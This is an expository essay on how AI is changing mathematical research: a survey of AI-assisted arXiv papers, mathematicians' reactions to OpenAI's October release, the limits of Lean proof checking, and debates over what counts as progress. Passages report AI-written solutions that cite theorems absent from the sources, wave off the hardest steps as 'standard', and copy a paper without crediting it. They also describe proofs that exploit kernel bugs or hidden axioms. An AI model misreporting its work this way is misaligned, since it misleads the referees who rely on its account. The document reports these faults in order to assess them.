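*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) studied how mathematicians were using AI in everyday research just before the October release. It covered all 32,944 mathematics papers posted on arXiv between March 1 and August 20, 2026. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, read each paper and filled in a questionnaire about its authors' use of AI, supporting each answer with a quotation from the paper.

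A total of 3,575 papers disclosed some use of AI, most often to improve the language or formatting. In 1,712 papers, the AI contributed to the mathematics, for example by helping to construct or check a proof. The share of such papers grew from 1.4% in March to 14.1% in August. Analysts have been slower than combinatorialists to adopt the tools, and researchers who study PDEs have been slower still.

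| Field | Papers | With a mathematical contribution from AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics | 3,382 | 397 | 11.7% |
| Classical analysis | 547 | 43 | 7.9% |
| Functional analysis | 988 | 52 | 5.3% |
| Complex variables | 455 | 16 | 3.5% |
| Analysis of PDEs | 3,035 | 67 | 2.2% |
| All mathematics | 32,944 | 1,712 | 5.2% |

Jin and colleagues cannot say whether the differences come from the mathematics, local habits or people's willingness to admit using AI. The mathematics probably explains some of them, since many questions in classical analysis concern a single inequality rather than a long chain of estimates.

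The questionnaire produced 717 records of named open problems from the 1,712 papers. Of these, 510 are labelled resolved, 93 partly resolved, 103 still open and 11 unclear. The 71% labelled resolved is not a success rate, because people rarely write a paper about a problem their AI system failed to solve. The labels are also based on what each paper's authors wrote about their own work, with no check of the mathematics.

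Some labels are wrong, or at least misleading. The oldest "resolved" problem is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948. Another entry is a vanishing theorem that Alexander Grothendieck proved in the 1950s. The papers may contain new or computer-checked proofs, but neither theorem was an open problem. The sum-product conjecture appears twice because two papers report disproofs. Jin and colleagues also report that the average paper has 1.93 pages and about 106,000 characters, which cannot both be right. They were still checking a sample of the answers by hand when they published, so the error rate is unknown and 510 is best read as the number of claims.

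Within those limits, the mix of problems in the records is much more ordinary than the top of djbinder's ranking. Only 329 records give the year the problem was posed. Of those problems, 92 date from before 2000 and 36 from 2026. Counterexamples make up 35% of the claimed resolutions, well above the share in the October release. Small, recent questions may be easier to refute, which would explain why people who mostly saw such refutations in the summer concluded that AI systems were good at little else.

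### Three analysis problems from the survey

Jin and colleagues list the 50 oldest problems labelled "resolved" in their questionnaire, nine of which belong at least partly to analysis. They come from the same months as the rest of the survey, so they are not part of OpenAI's release, but they show how much the histories of "resolved" problems can vary.

Stefan Banach posed one of the problems in 1932. In three dimensions, it concerns solid bodies that are symmetric about their centre and whose flat slices through the centre can all be made to match one another by stretching and turning. Spheres and stretched spheres have this property, and Banach asked, in the language of normed spaces and for any number of dimensions, whether anything else does. Auerbach, Mazur and Ulam showed in 1935 that nothing else does when the slices are two-dimensional. Aryeh Dvoretzky's work of 1959 dealt with infinite-dimensional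 spaces, and Mikhael Gromov settled the case of even-dimensional slices in 1967. Three-dimensional slices were not settled until 2023. Geometers had been unable to settle the remaining cases for more than fifty years when a paper from August 2026, whose authors used several versions of ChatGPT and GPT-5.6 Sol, reported a proof of the conjecture that there are no other examples.

The second is a PDE problem from 1980. When a drum vibrates at a single pure tone, the height u of its skin satisfies

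Δu + λu = 0,

with u = 0 along the rim, where λ depends on the pitch. On a round drum, some tones make a pattern of concentric rings, and the skin then meets the rim at the same slope all the way round. Carlos Berenstein conjectured that no other shape can do this. James Serrin had already proved it in 1971 for the lowest tone, in which the whole skin moves up or down together. His method depends on u having the same sign everywhere and fails for higher tones. According to the survey, an August paper that used ChatGPT 5.6 disproves the conjecture in the plane, so a drum of some other shape has this property. The problem interested specialists in several areas, but far fewer than had worked on Banach's.

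The third, Erdős problem 906, has almost no literature. The problem is whether there is a function, smooth on the whole complex plane, for which any infinite selection of its derivatives has zeros arbitrarily close to every point of the plane. The sine function doesn't work, because the zeros of all its derivatives lie on a single line. Erdős wrote in 1982 that the problem had been solved more than ten years earlier, but he gave no reference, and people who later looked for the proof did not find it. A 2026 paper that used GPT-5.6 Sol reports that such a function exists. If Erdős remembered correctly, the paper replaced a lost proof. That is worth doing, but it is very different from completing Banach's programme, and the survey counts each as one record.

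### What mathematicians said in the first days

The editors of Proofs and Prompts asked for short reactions to the October release and began publishing them on October 8. They printed names without affiliations so that students and senior professors would appear on equal terms. Most contributors wrote before they had studied any of the papers closely, and people with strong feelings were probably more likely to write. The collection is therefore weak evidence about the mathematics, although it is a good record of the mood.

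Roman Sauer was among those who could already judge part of the release. His favourite technique replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages. He found the technique, and two recent papers that use it, in the model's solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and wrote that he was stunned. He concluded that mathematicians should broaden their idea of what they do, because retreating to whatever still seems uniquely human would leave them with a shrinking role.

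Nicholas Williams was more ambivalent. He wrote that the release had taught mathematicians many new facts, but that they still had to digest the papers and decide which conjectures were worth making. He was sad that the ability to solve problems might no longer set a mathematician apart. Henry Bradford worried about students. It takes years to become good enough to contribute anything new, and he was no longer sure that bright young people would have a reason to put in the effort.

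Wilton's comment was among the harshest. He argued that open problems are a resource that mathematicians built up over generations, and that they give a field its long-term goals. He accused OpenAI of destroying that resource for money, and criticised it for leaving its papers unsigned and not submitting them to journals. He also thought the quality of the writing varied wildly and that it would take months to work through the problems he cared about.

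Other reactions were similarly varied. The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (2026) opens with a mathematician's remark that a human who had done this would receive "an instant Fields Medal". The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), objecting that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done".

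The association's more specific complaint concerns an advisory group on AI at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI says it consulted the group and drew on its recommendations when deciding how to publish. The association replies that the group's first recommendation was that companies should not test their internal models on advanced mathematical problems. Both statements can be true, since OpenAI could have ignored that recommendation and still followed the group's advice on publishing.

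Aaronson dismissed the objection that nobody had asked, imagining G. H. Hardy making the same objection to Ramanujan. He stressed that the association speaks only for its members. But he also wants mathematicians and computer scientists to press AI companies to behave better, and thinks human understanding should stay at the centre of the subject. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences where people can study the main results.

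## What a machine-checked proof settles and what it leaves open

Specialists may need months to work through OpenAI's October manuscripts, but a computer can check a Lean proof without waiting for them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, recommends asking four questions before relying on such a check: whether the Lean statement matches the written theorem, whether the code compiles, which axioms it uses, and whether a second checking program agrees. The check is only as trustworthy as the checking program, axioms, library definitions and formal statement it depends on.

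### The checking program, the axioms and the library

*Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes a system in which a small trusted kernel checks untrusted proofs. The kernel examines every step, so it doesn't matter whether a proof comes from a professor or a language model. However, a bug in the kernel could cause it to accept a false theorem.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open question about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a different bug in each program. Lean's developers released a fix one hour after receiving a report of the kernel bug. Nanoda's bug had already been fixed, so an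 up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, is sceptical of second checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) says he knows of no case where one caught an error that the main kernel had missed. But there have been few such errors to catch, and checkers have improved since. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) describes a command that rechecks a proof with several kernels. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one of these kernels, con-leche, and a proof that it is consistent. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent and doesn't rule out bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program.

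Mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. A kernel error is therefore unlikely to explain why several current checkers accept a certificate.

Running the check can still be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could compile it only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

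The axioms are easier to inspect. Most Lean proofs use at most three standard ones:

- Two statements are equal if each implies the other.
- Mathematicians may treat equivalent objects as equal, as they do when they count hours around a clock.
- One can choose an element from any non-empty collection.

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) cites work showing how to translate between ordinary set theory and a close relative of Lean's logic. One direction needs extra assumptions about very large sets, but few analysts would worry about those.

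An author could cheat by declaring the desired theorem as a new axiom, or by filling a gap in the proof with Lean's placeholder "sorry". Both can be detected with a single command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that the main files of OpenAI's August release contain neither.

The definitions usually come from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. It contains more than 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems, and human experts review additions to it. People would probably notice an incorrect definition of the integral quickly, because standard theorems about integrals would fail.

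The risk is greater when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of new code. In Axiom Math's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. By contrast, Leech and colleagues report that the statement of OpenAI's theorem on zeros of the zeta function takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function. A specialist can check those nine lines in an afternoon, even if reading the proof would take months.

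The formal statement itself still needs checking. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit of 26 Lean files behind claims on its own website. Six kernels accepted every file. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems now relied on an axiom that the site had not listed. Thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. This is one small self-audit, but the errors were in the descriptions, which kernels do not check.

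### When a derivative does not exist

In Lean, a function has to return a value for every input, so Mathlib defines "deriv f x" as the usual derivative of f at x if there is one, and as 0 if there isn't. This lets users write down a derivative before proving that it exists, but it changes the meaning of some familiar statements. For example, "deriv f x = 0" is also true when f has no derivative at x.

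Let f(x) = 0 for x < 0 and f(x) = 1 for x ≥ 0. The graph is flat on both sides of the jump, so the derivative there is 0. At x = 0 there is no derivative, and Lean returns 0. The formal statement

deriv f x = 0 for every x

is therefore true, although f is not constant. Requiring f to be continuous would not help. In the nineteenth century Karl Weierstrass constructed a continuous function with no derivative anywhere, and Lean gives it a derivative of 0 everywhere.

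The condition that repairs the statement is differentiability:

If f is differentiable at every x, and deriv f x = 0 for every x, then f is constant.

Now "deriv f x" has its ordinary meaning at every point. For any a < b, the mean value theorem gives a point c between them with f(b) − f(a) = f′(c)(b − a). Since f′(c) = 0, f(a) and f(b) are equal.

The same convention can let a function satisfy a formally stated PDE without being a real solution. In the earlier example of the heat equation on a ring of circumference 2π, suppose the temperature u is always 1 on one half of the ring and −1 on the other. Real heat would smooth out the two jumps immediately. But the time derivative of u is 0, and Lean's first and second derivatives in x are also 0 everywhere, including at the jumps. The formal equation becomes 0 = μ × 0, and u satisfies it. The squared temperature added up around the ring stays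 at 2π, although the theorem proved at the start requires it to decay exponentially.

How much harm the missing condition does depends on the claim. If someone tried to prove that every solution decays, they would fail because the formal statement is false. Buzzard gives a similar example from number theory, a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, nobody can prove it, and the failure would draw attention to the mistake. But Lean would accept a proof that some solution never evens out, and the mistake could go unnoticed.

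### Reading a formal PDE statement

The person auditing a PDE theorem has to compare the formal statement, and every definition it uses, with the original question. For a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, the comparison should cover at least the following:

- **Smoothness.** The statement has to say where and for how long the velocity, pressure and force have the derivatives that the equation uses.
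- **Integrals.** Mathlib also gives the value 0 to the integral of a function that has no finite integral. A flow with infinite energy would therefore satisfy "the energy is at most 1" unless the statement separately requires the integral to exist.
- **Division.** Lean sets 1/0 to 0, so a force of 1/(1 − t)² has the harmless value 0 at t = 1. The auditor has to look at what happens as t approaches 1.
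- **Setting.** The number of dimensions, the choice between all of space and a periodic box, and the conditions on the initial velocity should all match.
- **Order of choices.** "For every viscosity there is a force" is a weaker claim than "there is one force that works for every viscosity".
- **What counts as a solution.** Alternative C of the prize problem is a claim that no solution of a certain kind exists. If the formal definition of a solution accidentally demanded something impossible, the claim would be trivially true.

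A simple test can catch some mistakes of the last kind. With no force and no initial motion, a fluid at rest should count as a solution, and this should be easy to prove in Lean. If it isn't, the definition is probably wrong.

### Automatic formalization and the Navier–Stokes proof

Until recently, people had to translate proofs into Lean or a similar language by hand. Hales's own project on the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 person-years and produced about 500,000 lines. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. used AI to formalize the prime number theorem, but people still had to help when the system got stuck. By March 2026 the company had used AI to formalize the solution of the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions in about 500,000 lines, later pruned to about 200,000. The project on Fermat's Last Theorem followed in September 2026.

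Analysts can now formalize their own work. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model, and spoke about the method at Imperial College London's PDE seminar. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, are generally optimistic about AI but warn that a rushed effort to formalize everything could do lasting damage. One reason to share their concern is that if AI systems write millions of lines that other projects import, a wrong definition could affect many theorems before anybody reads it.

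Hansen, Bastounis and Circelli distinguish two tasks that people call automatic formalization. In one, somebody has already translated the theorem's statement correctly into Lean, and the AI system only has to find some proof that Lean accepts. In the other, the system has to translate the whole text, including each step of the written proof. A system can succeed at the easier task by replacing a faulty step with a different one. Lean then confirms the theorem, but the written proof may still be wrong.

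One of their examples is the mismatch between OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version. Reed (2026), in a news report for El-Balad, traces it to Lemma 8.6, where one version has "m + 4" and the other has "m + 5". The difference is in an intermediate step, not the final theorem. It gives no reason to doubt the Lean proof, but it matters to anyone trying to learn the method from the paper, because Lean has not checked that text. Lei and Ren's simplified proof is useful partly because they wrote it for people to read and check.

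Hansen and two coauthors also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. The result covers all possible texts, so it rules out a perfect automatic translator, but a PDE specialist can still compare one Lean statement with the Clay Institute's official wording. Even a perfect match would not answer the objection, reported by Howlett, that the official wording allows an external force.

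### Errors in the October release

Leech and colleagues reported on October 10 that 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean certificate. By November 12, Xena put the share of papers with Lean code at about 45%. Some of the increase may come from broader counting, because the later figure includes papers with any Lean code, even without a complete certificate.

Xena counted 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of those 38 papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

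When Leech and colleagues made their count, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals. A month later, Buzzard wrote that people had still not run the four tests systematically, though he had no reason to expect failures. As far as the public record shows, the unchecked certificates are probably sound, but calling them "certified" implies more than anyone has verified.

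The papers without Lean code have a worse record. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's release notes warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. The company withdrew three papers the next day. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) explains that a sign error invalidated the argument in one paper and that the other two depended on a construction from that paper. None of the three had a Lean proof, and Lean would not have accepted the faulty step.

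By October 10, OpenAI had repaired 14 other manuscripts, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. The withdrawals and repairs affect 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. If all 17 were among the roughly 400 papers without Lean code, the rate for those papers would be about 4%. Both figures are probably too low, because few people had read the papers closely after only four days.

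Even a low error rate matters when papers depend on each other. Suppose that each unformalized paper has a 4% chance of needing repair or withdrawal, and that errors occur independently. A result that rests on three such papers, including the one that proves it, then has about a 12% chance of containing a problem. The October proof about solving polynomial equations in fractions is one such result.

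A formal proof in Lean must either include proofs of the earlier results it uses or state them explicitly as assumptions. If it assumes them, the check establishes only that the conclusion follows from them, and the reader still has to find out whether they are true.

### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

Expert referees can check some of what Lean does not. The best recent test of such refereeing on AI proofs is the second batch of First Proof, a project in which mathematicians measure what AI systems can do in research. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. They discarded candidates that a search or a standard argument could answer. In preliminary tests, several AI models failed on all ten problems.

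The team ran the four competing systems itself, so it knew that nobody had helped them. Each system received the ten problems once and had 24 hours. One system failed to answer one problem for technical reasons, which left 39 solutions. The organisers replaced the systems' names with those of animals. Two or three specialists, from a group of 30 referees, graded each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or a rejection.

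Four systems together produced passing solutions to seven of the ten problems. A solution passed if it was flawless or needed only minor revisions. The best system passed on six problems. Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed and 19 were rejected.

| System | Passing solutions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
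| Momus (Princeton) | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil and Moonshot both relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. Moonshot cost about 40 times as much as the model alone but passed the same number of problems. Technical faults disrupted Momus's run, so its score may understate what the system can do.

One problem concerned a heat equation with random noise and an extra push whenever the temperature crosses zero. The question was whether the system can have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. Three mathematicians had taken four to five weeks to show that it can't. ProofCouncil proved this for $313 by a different method and obtained a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

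ChatGPT's solution to the same problem looked complete, but it cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere (outside a set of measure zero). The whole difficulty of the problem was in the difference between the two. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would struggle to find the error. Lean would have caught it, because it accepts a use of a theorem only when the theorem's exact conditions are met.

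Lean would also expose several of the other faults the referees complained about. Solutions often treated routine steps in great detail and then dismissed the hardest one as "standard arguments". In a geometry problem contributed by Larry Guth, ChatGPT cited an earlier paper of his for a theorem equivalent to the desired result, then deduced the answer from that theorem. Guth's paper contains no such theorem.

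Lean would not have detected the other problems the referees found. They found citation problems in at least 23 of the 39 solutions, and they also complained about missing diagrams, unexplained strategies and pedantic detail, including a justification of (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. But they had instructions not to grade a correct and comprehensible proof below "minor revisions" for bad writing or citations, so a pass is mainly a judgment of the mathematics.

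This kind of review takes a lot of expert time. Thirty referees met for two days to review 39 short solutions, which comes to about 60 person-days. At the same rate, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 person-days, or five working years for one person, and many of them are much longer than those solutions. It makes sense to use Lean for the line-by-line checking where possible and have experts concentrate on the statement, the literature and the ideas.

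### Novelty, importance, credit and insight

A correct proof need not be new. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem follows a 1995 exposition of the original argument. The formalization was a great achievement, but the theorem was already known, and Lean cannot record that. Novelty is hard even for experts to judge. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Scientific American that "Nothing in math is totally without precedent."

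Lean also checks the proof of a minor lemma by the same rules it would apply to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so passing the check doesn't show that a theorem is important. Only people who know the field can say which results others will use.

A proof checker also cannot assign credit. Three First Proof systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by closely following a paper by Richard Schwartz. Two of them didn't cite the paper, although they had copied even the labels in his diagrams. Referees said that a journal would probably have rejected such a submission from a human immediately, but Lean would have accepted a formal version. Similarly, the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes blowup does not help resolve the dispute, reported by Axios, over unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge.

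Understanding a proof takes further work after it has been checked. OpenAI's October release included a separate proof that Siegel zeros do not exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how mathematicians spent the following weeks producing simpler versions. Ben Green of the University of Oxford worked out an elegant one in conversation with an OpenAI model, and said that "no human originality is claimed". Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales generally doesn't read AI papers directly, but asks a model for the main ideas and then tries to fill in the details himself. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, was trying to use more elementary tools, which cut the proof to three pages.

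## What mathematicians mean by progress and by breakthrough

Companies, journalists and mathematicians have called many recent AI proofs breakthroughs. They use the word for at least five different achievements:

- closing a famous problem
- introducing a method that works on other problems
- improving people's understanding of why something is true
- making later work possible
- showing that a machine can do something it couldn't do before

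The last of these standards concerns AI, and the other four concern mathematics. A proof can do well by one standard and badly by another. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 is a good case because nine mathematicians wrote down their reactions at the time and other people have since built on the proof.

### How the counterexample works

Let U(n) be the largest number of pairs that can be exactly 1 apart among n points in the plane. Erdős showed in 1946 that a square grid gives at least n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, for some positive constant c. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that for every fixed ε > 0, U(n) is smaller than n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The best upper bound, a constant times n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

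We can find the grid's pairs by treating each grid point as a complex number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Two points are √m apart if their difference x + yi satisfies x² + y² = m. For m = 5 there are 8 such differences, including 1 + 2i and 2 − i. For m = 65 = 5 × 13 there are 16, and for m = 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 there are 32. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √m turns all these distances into 1. Each new prime factor that is one more than a multiple of 4 doubles the number of differences, but it also makes m larger, so the grid needs more points. Because these primes keep getting bigger, the gain is too slow to stop the exponent from approaching 1 as the grid grows.

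OpenAI's model made the number system grow instead. Arul Shankar, one of the nine contributors to the commentary by Alon and colleagues, explains that Erdős fixed the number system and varied the primes, whereas the new proof fixes the primes and varies the number system. In a larger system, one ordinary prime can split into more factors, which increases the choice of differences of length 1. Suppose a system of size d gives about Aᵈ points, each with about Bᵈ neighbours at distance 1. Then n = Aᵈ, and the number of pairs is about

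n × Bᵈ = n^(1+ε), where ε = log B / log A.

If B is greater than 1, ε is a fixed positive number and the conjecture is false. But other quantities also grow with the number system and could cancel the gain. Golod and Shafarevich's work from the 1960s supplies number systems in which those quantities grow slowly enough not to cancel it.

The short version of the proof in the commentary gives an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. With that value, n^ε reaches 2 only when n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Even an exponent this small refutes the conjecture, because the conjecture concerns what happens as n grows without limit.

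### Five judgments of one proof

The nine mathematicians had little doubt that the model had solved a famous problem. Bloom notes that Erdős had offered $500 for either a proof or a disproof. Gowers wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". He was imagining being asked for a quick opinion, and he said he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the paper in detail. Jacob Tsimerman, who has that background, would have accepted it for any journal. Even after the disproof, nobody knows where the growth of U(n) lies in the wide gap between n^(1+ε) and n^(4/3).

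Mathematicians were more reserved about the method. Gowers first heard of the result on a video call and mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening "adjusting my world view", because he expected a proof to need a major new idea. When he learned the next morning that the result was a counterexample, he felt "a big relief". Alon and colleagues trace the crucial ideas to three earlier groups of mathematicians, and coding theorists had already used similar towers of number systems. The new step was to use ever larger systems for a problem about points in the plane.

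When an AI system produces a proof, Bloom asks whether it has taught people something new about the problem, and for this proof he answered "a moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory has far more to contribute to such questions than people had suspected, but it contains no new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. People also helped explain the argument afterwards. The model's version used many primes and had to balance their number against other quantities. After reading it, Will Sawin saw that a single prime is enough, and the simplified proof takes only a few pages.

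The case for calling it a breakthrough grew stronger over the summer, as other mathematicians used its combination of old ideas as a method for other problems. By August OpenAI could list five follow-up papers by outside researchers. In one, Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. According to this conjecture, any set of n numbers must have close to n² different sums or close to n² different products. Another paper concerns how long a computer needs to find the two points in a set that are furthest apart. But Sawin found serious obstacles to extending the construction to two closely related problems, counting distinct distances in the plane and counting unit distances in three dimensions.

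The proof impressed nearly everyone as evidence of what a machine can do. Daniel Litt called it the first autonomous AI result he found "exciting in itself, as opposed to as a leading indicator". Shankar read the record of the model's reasoning and found that the model had mostly looked for a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture was true. Melanie Matchett Wood warned that one success doesn't account for all the times AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong.

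Litt also asked how many famous problems have short, clever solutions that specialists have missed. He could name only a few earlier examples, but he told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*) that "we're about to find out they're actually not that rare". Specialists may miss such solutions because they believe the wrong answer or don't know the relevant field. Litt finds this uncomfortable because it suggests that specialisation has kept mathematicians from finding some good results. A machine's success may therefore reflect how mathematicians divide their work as much as the machine's ability.

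### Understanding as the measure of progress

William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal for his work in geometry and topology, measured mathematicians' success by whether their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math". Tao (2026) quotes this passage, from Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*. Thurston also argued in the 1994 paper that mathematicians are not trying to meet a quota of theorems.

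The best argument for this standard is that two proofs of the same theorem can differ greatly in value. The PDE specialist Sergiu Klainerman gives several examples in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026). Abel proved that no general formula in radicals solves polynomial equations of degree five or higher. Galois then explained which equations can be solved this way by studying the symmetries of their roots. Abel had already settled the question, but Galois's theory transformed algebra, and mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof.

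Another of Klainerman's examples comes from analysis. The uniformization theorem implies that any closed surface can acquire constant curvature if one rescales lengths by a suitable factor at each point, leaving angles unchanged. The classical proof uses complex analysis. A later proof treats the problem as a PDE. If the surface has curvature K and the factor is eᵘ, the new curvature is e^(−2u)(K − Δu). Setting this equal to a constant c gives

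Δu = K − c e^(2u),

and the task is to find a function u that solves it. This proof settled nothing new about surfaces, so anyone counting solved problems would give it no credit. But it suggested a similar problem in higher dimensions, and Hamilton and Perelman took the geometric use of PDEs much further in their proof of the Poincaré conjecture.

Tao reaches a similar position by starting with a simple goal, to solve as many problems as possible, and repairing it each time it fails. Pursuing that goal alone produces a flood of wrong proofs, so someone must verify them. A verified proof may be incomprehensible, so someone must explain it. Even a clear explanation does little if nobody takes it up. The repaired goal has five stages:

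1. Somebody finds a proof.
2. People or machines verify it.
3. Somebody explains it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians digest it, accept it and use it in their own work.
5. The result enters the standard theory and textbooks of its field.

Tao calls the last stage canonicalization and considers it the most valuable and the slowest. Mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality and find "its right proof rather than its first proof". This work produced the theory that AI systems learn from.

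Counting solutions used to be a reasonable way to measure progress, because people who solved a hard problem usually also developed techniques, trained students and wrote explanations. Tao argues that the count will stop measuring progress once it becomes the aim, an effect known as Goodhart's law. AI systems can produce more solutions without doing this other work, and AI companies have a financial reason to pursue achievements that are easy to announce. Tao wants mathematicians to give less prestige to being first and more to explaining, refereeing and writing textbooks. He also suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, so a Lean-verified proof that nobody can explain would not be ready to publish.

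In September 2026 Tao and 24 other Fields Medallists signed an open letter on AI in mathematics. The letter describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy for achieving the primary goal of conceptual understanding" (quoted in Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*). Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, similarly calls human understanding the product of mathematical work, and theorems and proofs its "residue".

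Not every mathematician works with this goal in mind. Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that "when you're zoomed in, you just want to win". This is compatible with Thurston's standard, because a mathematician's motive for working on a problem can differ from what others gain from the solution. But it suggests that competition to be first has produced much of the understanding that Thurston and Tao value, and that people may do less of this work if machines always solve the problems first.

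### The value of an answer nobody understands yet

The philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could say whether any mathematical statement is true. He thought it would be a disaster for mathematics, because people invent new concepts and methods while searching for proofs. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) discuss this thought experiment and conclude that producing correct proofs is not, by itself, a contribution to mathematics.

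The unit distance problem suggests that even Rav's oracle would be useful. It would have answered that Erdős's conjecture was false, which amounts to the first hint on Gowers's list. If Wood is right that suitable experts would have found a counterexample once they looked for one, that answer might have led people to the explanation. It would also have spared others from trying to prove something false.

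People can also use a theorem before they understand its proof. Number theorists, for example, can stop allowing for Siegel zeros as soon as they trust a proof that none exist. An AI proof gives people an argument to study, unlike an oracle that only answers whether a statement is true.

Klainerman makes perhaps the strongest case for accepting the answer first, although he ranks ideas above results. If an AI system gave him an interesting proof, he would digest it, identify its essential ideas and develop them into methods that apply elsewhere. He expects that this would raise new questions and lead to a more general theory. He would welcome this, because it would leave him more time for the part of mathematics he enjoys most, finding concepts that unify what he already knows.

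His argument depends on the proof being worth studying, and he doubts that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is. He thinks its solutions are physically unrealistic and teach little about real fluids. He also thinks they are probably very unstable, though nobody has proved this. He would prefer a proof that solutions stay smooth for all initial conditions outside some exceptional set. This is a reasonable objection to the choice of problem, but it doesn't show that the answer has no value. The proof settled an official prize problem, and Lei and Ren already found it interesting enough to write a simpler version.

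Tao's account also allows for unexplained answers, since finding a proof is its first stage. The practical disagreement is over how much credit that stage deserves on its own and whether the later stages will follow. Cainelli and colleagues, who received 21 proposed solutions from OpenAI, think the value of new proofs and counterexamples depends on what mathematicians do with them, and that they are neither good nor bad in themselves.

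Explaining and building theories may not remain human work either. Gowers expects AI systems to become good at developing theories, writing definitions and asking questions. Klainerman reports that Tsimerman made a similar prediction at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, and calls it irresponsible, partly because it discourages young mathematicians. But even if a machine produced excellent theories, people would still have to learn them to gain understanding. Peter Scholze, another Fields Medallist, stresses this human element in comments published by the University of Edinburgh.

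### A comparison of AI and human papers

For results from AI systems to become part of a field, mathematicians need to know how the methods work, where they fail and what to try next. In *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, Ding (2026) examined how much AI and human texts discuss these matters across 11 problems, including the unit distance conjecture, the forced Navier–Stokes blowup and the unforced Euler blowup.

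Ding collected 58 human papers on the same problems and matched each AI text with up to five papers of similar length, which gave 31 pairs. Statistical models then scored the wording. For example, the model for methods was trained to distinguish papers about methods from announcements of results. Ding averaged the differences in score for each problem and gave all 11 problems equal weight. In the table, a difference of 1 equals one standard deviation, a measure of how much the human papers on the same problem vary.

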